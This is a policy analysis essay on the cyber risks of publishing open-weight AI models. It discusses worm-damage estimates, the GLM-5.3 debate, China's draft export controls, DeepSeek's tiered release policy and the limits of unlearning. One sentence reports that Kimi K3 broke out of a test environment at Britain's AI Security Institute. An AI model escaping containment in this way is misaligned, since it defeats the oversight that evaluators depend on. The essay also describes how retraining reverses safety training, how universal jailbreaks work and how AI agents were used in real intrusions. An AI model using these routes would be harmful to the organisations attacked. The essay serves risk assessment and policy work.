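The researchers estimated the danger by combining how many people could build such a worm, how many would want to, and how much damage it would do. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they also surveyed a small group of security experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). One scenario assumed no further progress in AI, and the other assumed an open-weight model that let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work.

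With such a model available, the expected damage from the first major worm rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 about tripled. Halstead and Righetti thought that with modest changes to their code, WannaCry and NotPetya could each have caused around $100 billion in damage. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had meant to limit the damage to Ukraine.

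These figures make a disaster plausible, but not likely in any one year. Greenblatt earlier equated $100 billion with about 0.1% of economic output, so an expected loss of $1 billion to $10 billion would be 0.001% to 0.01% of output. A widely useful open model might easily be worth more than that. But the estimate covers only worms, not espionage, theft or attacks on particular hospitals or power stations. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes would also care more about the $100 billion case than its probability suggests.

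The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and they disagreed widely about what states would be willing to do and how capable moderately skilled hackers are. Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat the numbers as orders of magnitude. The median expert had expected a model this helpful in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. The researchers now consider both dates conservative. They did not think any public model had met their standard when they wrote, but they found it hard to rule out that an open model at Mythos's level would meet it. GLM-5.3 may be that model, but nobody has published a trial testing it with moderately skilled hackers.

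### Lambert's claim and his partial retreat

Since April, Lambert had opposed what he called fearmongering about open models, though he admitted even then that he found a Mythos-level open model a harder case than those behind earlier alarms. A few weeks before 30 October, he went further, writing that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model, "the world would have been more or less fine."

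He did expect a clear increase in incidents, which would look "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He described his opponents as predicting substantial harms of a kind never seen before, from AI crippling the systems that society runs on. He saw no sign of that in GLM-5.3's first month.

Lambert qualified his view during Black October. On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by it but doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies work with software. He gave more credit to safety researchers who had spoken of a new period of instability. He now considered Mowshowitz's warning fairly reasonable, but thought the chaos had so far been limited to people running large digital products. He read reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working.

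Much of his original forecast held up. Incidents rose, as he had predicted. Meyers of CrowdStrike said that AI had not come up with new attack paths or novel exploits, and Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed level, both of which are consistent with an acceleration. His word "fine" held up less well, because intrusions increased, governments shut down websites in emergencies and security firms turned victims away. Anthropic's "severe" describes these conditions at least as well. The evidence up to the end of November does not support Wiblin's "actual disaster" or Greenblatt's figure.

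Lambert was also writing too early to treat the absence of a disaster as strong evidence. In GovAI's scenario, a hacker works for three months to develop an elite exploit. A hacker who started on the day GLM-5.3 came out would have finished at the end of November, well after both of Lambert's posts.

Very large attacks are rare, so a few months without one also tell us little about whether the danger has tripled. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an open model raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm from 3% to 9%, spread evenly over the year. The chance of three months with no such worm would fall only from about 99% to 98%. Even if the yearly chance were 80%, three months would pass without one about two times in three. The record so far is evidence against predictions of immediate collapse.

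### Why autumn is a poor test of April

Lambert's claim is about an open release of Mythos in April, when far fewer flaws had patches. By late August, Project Glasswing had given chosen defenders a head start of nearly five months. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai also carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights. An open release in April would probably have done more damage than the same release in August, but how much more depends on how many patches owners installed in between.

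GovAI's survey included a policy much like this sequence, in which vetted defenders have unrestricted access for four months before developers publish a model's weights. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would reduce the danger from worms compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months was enough, and some thought the later release would cancel most of the benefit. If the early access did help, a milder autumn is partly due to withholding Mythos Preview, and Lambert can't use it to show that withholding was unnecessary.

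He could answer that an open release in April would have given defenders the model too, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations were never invited into Glasswing. This is a fair point for organisations with the staff to use the model. But maintainers were already falling behind on repairs in May, and giving everyone a better tool for finding flaws would have added to their backlog.

The number of disclosed flaws, by contrast, makes October look worse than it was. Microsoft's customers could now fix every flaw in its update. A month in which defenders find and repair twice as many flaws may end up safer than a quiet one, provided people install the repairs. The rising count includes this defensive work, so it is not a measure of harm.

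Undetected attacks have the opposite effect. In October, researchers reported that someone had tampered with the update servers of the backup program AOMEI Backupper between April and July, so the public learned of it at least three months late. Spies have good reason to stay hidden. In November, the security company Kaspersky described a separate campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in manually, explored for about a day and then waited two weeks. After installing an AI agent, they took over the administrators' accounts in only three or four days. Some intrusions from the autumn of 2026 will probably be discovered in 2027, raising the count for these months.

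Attribution is the hardest problem. Google's researchers first saw criminals using ARTEX in late August, just as Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but the two are not necessarily connected, because ARTEX works with almost any model. Its documentation suggests that users can connect it to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies continued to circulate. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX and identified attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the data of about 67,000 customers, PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Firms Turn Down Work As Breeches Jump 100%* (2026) reported. Some of the increase may therefore have come from better software around existing models.

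Attackers also used closed models. TeamT5 found one group using Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company, and another firm traced an attack on a Western think tank to people who had consulted ChatGPT. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in closed models from xAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Until the providers fix these weaknesses, a closed model may give an attacker similar help.

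Investigators would need many more records like the ones CrowdStrike recovered from Vapor Panda before they could blame October's increase on GLM-5.3. The records would have to show which model the attackers ran and whether a weaker one had already failed at the same step. Proof that attackers used GLM-5.3 would not be enough on its own, because they might have succeeded with a weaker model.

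## October to December 2026: China and its developers begin to restrict open models

The rivals who might publish a similar model if an American company didn't are mostly Chinese. In the autumn of 2026, the Chinese government proposed controls on exporting AI that can attack important systems, and four leading Chinese developers limited what they released or set conditions for releasing it. GLM-5.3 was already public, so these restrictions can only affect later models.

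### China's draft export rule

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence to export the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the commerce ministry cited the risk that non-state attackers or other malicious groups would use AI against critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems.

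The draft would ban exports of technology that generates malicious code but only restrict technology that finds vulnerabilities, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) explains. Officials could apply this distinction to a specialised tool, but it is harder to apply to a general model like GLM-5.3, which can find a flaw and then write the exploit. The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software had much the same difficulty.

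The draft would also restrict exports of the core technology, including weights, of general models trained on "important data" if they have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max have about 2 trillion parameters. Neither size nor ranking measures danger directly. A smaller model can be good at hacking, as Newsom objected when he vetoed California's bill, and a model drops out of the top ten when others overtake it but remains just as useful to an attacker.

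The rule's effect on open weights is uncertain. The Straits Times reports that it would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and that exports involving open-source AI would get simpler procedures such as automatic licensing. But new weights are not in the public domain until someone publishes them, so the exemption does not settle whether a company may publish them. If licensing is automatic, companies could still release new weights by default.

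The ministries allowed a month for comments, and Ding and Anderson still described the rule as a draft in mid-November. One part took effect at once, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance and to register transfers already under way. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the list and thinks Beijing is gathering data before it decides what to license.

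### What Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba changed

Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' hacking ability, and soon their ability in biology, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm".

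Ding and Anderson describe what the companies chose to do but give no test scores for the altered models, so it is unclear from their account how much offensive ability the companies removed. Moonshot had a recent reason for concern because its earlier model, Kimi K3, had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other organisations' websites.

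### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek went further and published a rule for future models. It posted a summary of its risk policy on its website on 3 December. *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, sets out the policy's three levels, each of which requires a different degree of proof before DeepSeek may publish a model's weights.

| Level | The model's ability | Condition for publishing its weights |
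|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails and explicit approval; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | DeepSeek may not publish unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin |

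A red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after safeguards with the level DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company assigns separate levels for four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model could therefore be L1 in biology and L3 in hacking, rather than receiving an average score that understates the hacking risk. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

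The policy treats downloadable weights and DeepSeek's online service as separate releases. The company must test candidates for open release without the safeguards that surround its online service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek had already found its R1 model "relatively unsafe" without external risk controls, although the model scored slightly above average on six safety benchmarks, tech360.tv reported in 2025.

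At L1 the policy follows the marginal-risk argument, since anyone can already download a stronger model. At L3 it is precautionary, because DeepSeek keeps the weights private when the evidence is unclear. The American testing framework reportedly exempts all open models, so on this point DeepSeek's own policy is stricter than the US government's rules for American companies.

As with the threshold that Ball proposed in May, other developers' releases move the boundary between L1 and L2. Suppose, with invented scores, that the strongest open model scores 80 in hacking, the frontier is at 100 and serious danger begins at 85. A DeepSeek model that scores 84 is L2 and needs approval. If a less careful company then publishes a model that scores 90, DeepSeek's next model can score 89, which is past the danger point, and still be L1. The least cautious developer therefore determines how much every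 company with this policy can release without a red-line analysis.

Where L3 begins also depends on which models DeepSeek counts as the frontier. If it includes restricted systems, such as the version of Astra with its full hacking abilities, it could publish very capable models without reaching L3. If it counts only models that the public can use, L3 begins at a much lower level of capability.

The press reports show what DeepSeek has promised, but not how it will apply the policy to a model. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) describes the policy as an internal framework overseen by the company's ethics committee. DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks before without publishing the results. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported in 2025 that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce their findings.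 Outsiders could judge the new policy much better if DeepSeek published the scores and the red-line analysis for its next large model.

### Safety, strategy and profit

The companies had reasons besides safety. Charles Li of the research firm TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees AI hacking ability as a strategic asset, so it may want to keep that ability from foreigners rather than from everyone. An export rule fits this motive because it does not limit what people inside China can do with a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an earlier shift of this kind, in which Chinese leaders prioritized economic stimulus after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, then promised new AI laws once R1 had made them more confident.

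Profit could explain Alibaba's decision. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese companies gained users and trust by publishing weights but gave up revenue. Once a company has those users, it can charge for its best model and give away smaller ones. In early December, TechNode reported that Alibaba had published a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. A company worried only about misuse might do the same. Tencent's and Moonshot's changes are harder to explain by profit, since removing a function makes a model less useful to some customers, though both companies could have been preparing for the export rule.

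Motives matter more for how long the restraint will last than for the next release. A company that withholds weights to make money will publish them again when publishing is more profitable, and a government that wants a strategic advantage may relax the rule once it has a stronger model in reserve.

The earlier calculation showed that a rival's likely release does not by itself justify a developer's own. Even temporary restraint also weakens the claim that someone else will always publish. Suppose that five developers could each publish a dangerous model in a given year, and each independently has a 40% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one publishes is about 92%. If four of them cut their chance to 10%, it falls to 61%, and if all five do, to 41%. Restraint by four companies can therefore delay a release, but the fifth company's choice still matters a great deal. A government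 rule that binds all five could do more than separate promises, provided that it covers open weights.

### Removing the skill

Tencent and Moonshot's approach would largely settle the dispute if it worked. A model that could repair software but not attack it would give defenders most of what they want, and a developer could publish its weights with much less worry. A developer can try to build such a model by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, or by training a finished model to refuse certain requests or forget certain knowledge.

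Changes made after training are easy to undo. In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which reviews the research. Training a model on a small number of harmful examples can reverse its safety training, and an attacker can get the model itself to write them. "Unlearning" methods tend to hide knowledge instead of deleting it, and researchers have defeated some of the best methods by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

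Filtering hazardous material out of the training data lasts longer than patching a model afterwards. In several studies, models trained on filtered data resisted later harmful training far better than patched models and did equally well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the model the missing information, for instance by attaching a manual or connecting it to a search tool. Researchers also generally do not know which training material produces which ability.

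That gap in knowledge is a bigger problem for hacking than for biology. Growing a dangerous virus depends on particular facts, which a developer can try to leave out of the training data. Carlini and colleagues traced Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general gains in coding and reasoning, which no company will remove from a programming model. Removing every document about exploits might slow the model down without stopping it from working out an attack from the code.

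There is also little evidence about how the removal affects defensive skill. Ding and Anderson report that the recent Chinese models have better defensive abilities than older ones, but they might have improved more without the removal. Some defensive work, such as reading event logs or correcting bad settings, probably needs little knowledge of exploits. Deciding which flaws to repair first needs much more, as Baloo argued.

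A developer could settle much of this with one experiment. It would test the model on attacks and repairs before and after the removal, then pay a skilled team to restore the lost ability. Suppose the model solves 50 of 100 exploit tasks before the removal, 10 after it, and 45 once the team has spent $10,000 on retraining. The removal would stop only people without $10,000, and not even them for long, because anyone who retrained the model could upload that version for others to download. If retraining raised the score only to 12, and the removal had barely lowered the repair score, publishing the weights would be much easier to defend. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no current method could eliminate the risk.

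### Two rules for publishing weights

The November framework and DeepSeek's policy appeared within weeks of each other. Both sort models into three groups and accept that some weights should stay private, but they differ in what a developer must find out before deciding whether to release them.

| | DeepSeek's policy | November framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | DeepSeek, supervised by its own ethics committee | The developer, with outside audits for the most capable models |
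| What they measure | Ability compared with other models in each risk area, without the online service's filters | The most a well-funded attacker could get from the weights, what the model adds to existing tools, and how well society could cope |
| What happens by default | Publication at L1, publication after approval at L2, no publication at L3 | Publication in the green zone, restricted or staged release in yellow, suspension in red |

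Testing a model with its service's filters turned off is a weaker test than the framework recommends. The model may still refuse requests, so the results partly reflect its willingness to help rather than its ability. The framework asks developers to retrain and edit the weights as a criminal would, then measure what the model can do. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way. If DeepSeek's red-line analysis includes such retraining, the two rules are similar. If it doesn't, DeepSeek could approve weights that someone could retrain to be much more dangerous within a few days of publication.

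The framework also includes society's ability to withstand attacks, so a model that was too dangerous to release in April could be acceptable in August if owners had installed enough fixes during the adaptation period. This criterion is hard to apply because a developer would have to know how many machines around the world were still vulnerable.

DeepSeek includes loss of control among its four risk areas, while the framework leaves it out, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. DeepSeek's choice is more cautious, and Greenblatt would worry that it could block a release that helps safety researchers.

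The framework gives GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice because security partners examined the model before Z.ai published it. Z.ai is one of the framework's two authors, so it is describing its own conduct. Epoch AI later used the published model to break into Firefox, which shows that a careful release process can still make a dangerous model public.

Both rules are also limited by what tests can establish. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a literal reading of DeepSeek's L3 would make it a permanent ban, because the company could never document a safety margin, while a loose reading would reduce it to a paperwork requirement.

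Zhang's remedy is to describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. DeepSeek could then claim, for example, that a team of five skilled hackers with $100,000 could not build a self-spreading exploit with the model in three months. An outside tester could check that claim. The claim would not cover states or richer criminals, but readers would know which danger the company had ruled out.

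### What restriction would cost

American companies already rely heavily on Chinese open models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that American users sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren (2026) takes the figure from a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. OpenRouter makes it easy to try different models, so its customers may not be typical. The figure also leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines, so it could be a drastic underestimate, according to the report.

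Price is a large part of Chinese models' appeal. The House report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Companies can also adapt open weights to their own needs. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered it "limited flexibility".

A rule like DeepSeek's would put only part of this benefit at risk. A company can sell access to a closed model cheaply, so some of the saving would remain if the weights stayed private. A business that wants a cheap model for customer service does not need one that can hack as well as the best models. Restricting only L3 models would leave it plenty of choice, though Anysphere might have to build on a weaker model.

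The losses to research and to the distribution of power are harder to make up for. Outsiders who have a model's weights can check the developer's claims, simulate attacks realistically, and adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. Studying smaller open models can't replace scrutiny of the strongest models, which need it most. The November framework suggests giving vetted researchers and auditors access, but the developer would still control the model, as under similar proposals from 2023.

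### The House report and export controls

The House report recommends tighter controls on chips and action against distillation (training one model on another's answers). More unusually, it also recommends building an American alternative. The government would give developers computing power and shared testing facilities, buy their models for federal use, and find a lawful way for them to train on the output of leading closed models. Uren supports this because attempts to hold back Chinese laboratories have not worked as hoped, but he finds the report vague about the specific risks of using Chinese models.

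This advice is more about who makes the models than how dangerous they are. Attackers could use American weights as easily as Chinese ones, and an open model trained on a leading closed model's answers could acquire its hacking ability. The shared testing facilities could limit the danger if developers had to pass a hostile-retraining test before receiving public money. This condition would also give small developers access to a test that few could afford alone.

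Export controls are weak once weights are public, though Khawam argues that they can still work at the right chokepoints. A government can require a licence for the weights before they are published, and China's draft might apply at that stage. After publication, it can restrict the machines needed to run them. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters needs about two terabytes of memory, far more than a desktop computer has, but an attacker may be able to rent the hardware.

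Governments can also pressure the websites that host models. The November framework suggests that these platforms check their customers and watch for misuse, since the developer no longer can. A platform could remove a version that someone has stripped of its refusals, making it harder for beginners to find, but skilled attackers would keep their copies and pass them on. Controls on chips and platforms therefore do more to delay the next dangerous model or slow the spread of the last one than to take a model away from people who already have it.

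### Where the two framings now meet

By December 2026, consequentialists and supporters of precaution had reason to support much of the same rule for open weights. Under this rule, a developer would publish models that add little to what anyone can already download. It would test more capable models before release by retraining them as an attacker might, and would give defenders access first. A consequentialist can justify the tests because publication is irreversible, and a supporter of precaution can accept publishing the weaker models because withholding them protects nobody. Both also had reason to want an outside judge, because the developer keeps the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the harm.

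The two framings still lead to different decisions when a very capable model passes an imperfect test. Suppose, using the earlier illustrative figures of a benefit of 100 and a loss of 10,000 in a catastrophe, that the model has a 1.5% chance of causing one. Publishing it has an expected value of −50. The developer then runs a retraining test that would expose a real danger half the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 0.76% and the expected value rises to about 24. A consequentialist with no better option would now publish. Someone applying DeepSeek's L3 rule would refuse, because a test that misses half the dangers does not demonstrate a safety margin.

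A better test would narrow this disagreement. If the test missed only one danger in twenty, a clean result would cut the chance of catastrophe to less than 0.08%, and many supporters of precaution might accept that as a safety margin. They would still object to L1, under which DeepSeek can publish a dangerous model without a red-line analysis because another company has already published a worse one, while a consequentialist would see no point in withholding the model in that case.
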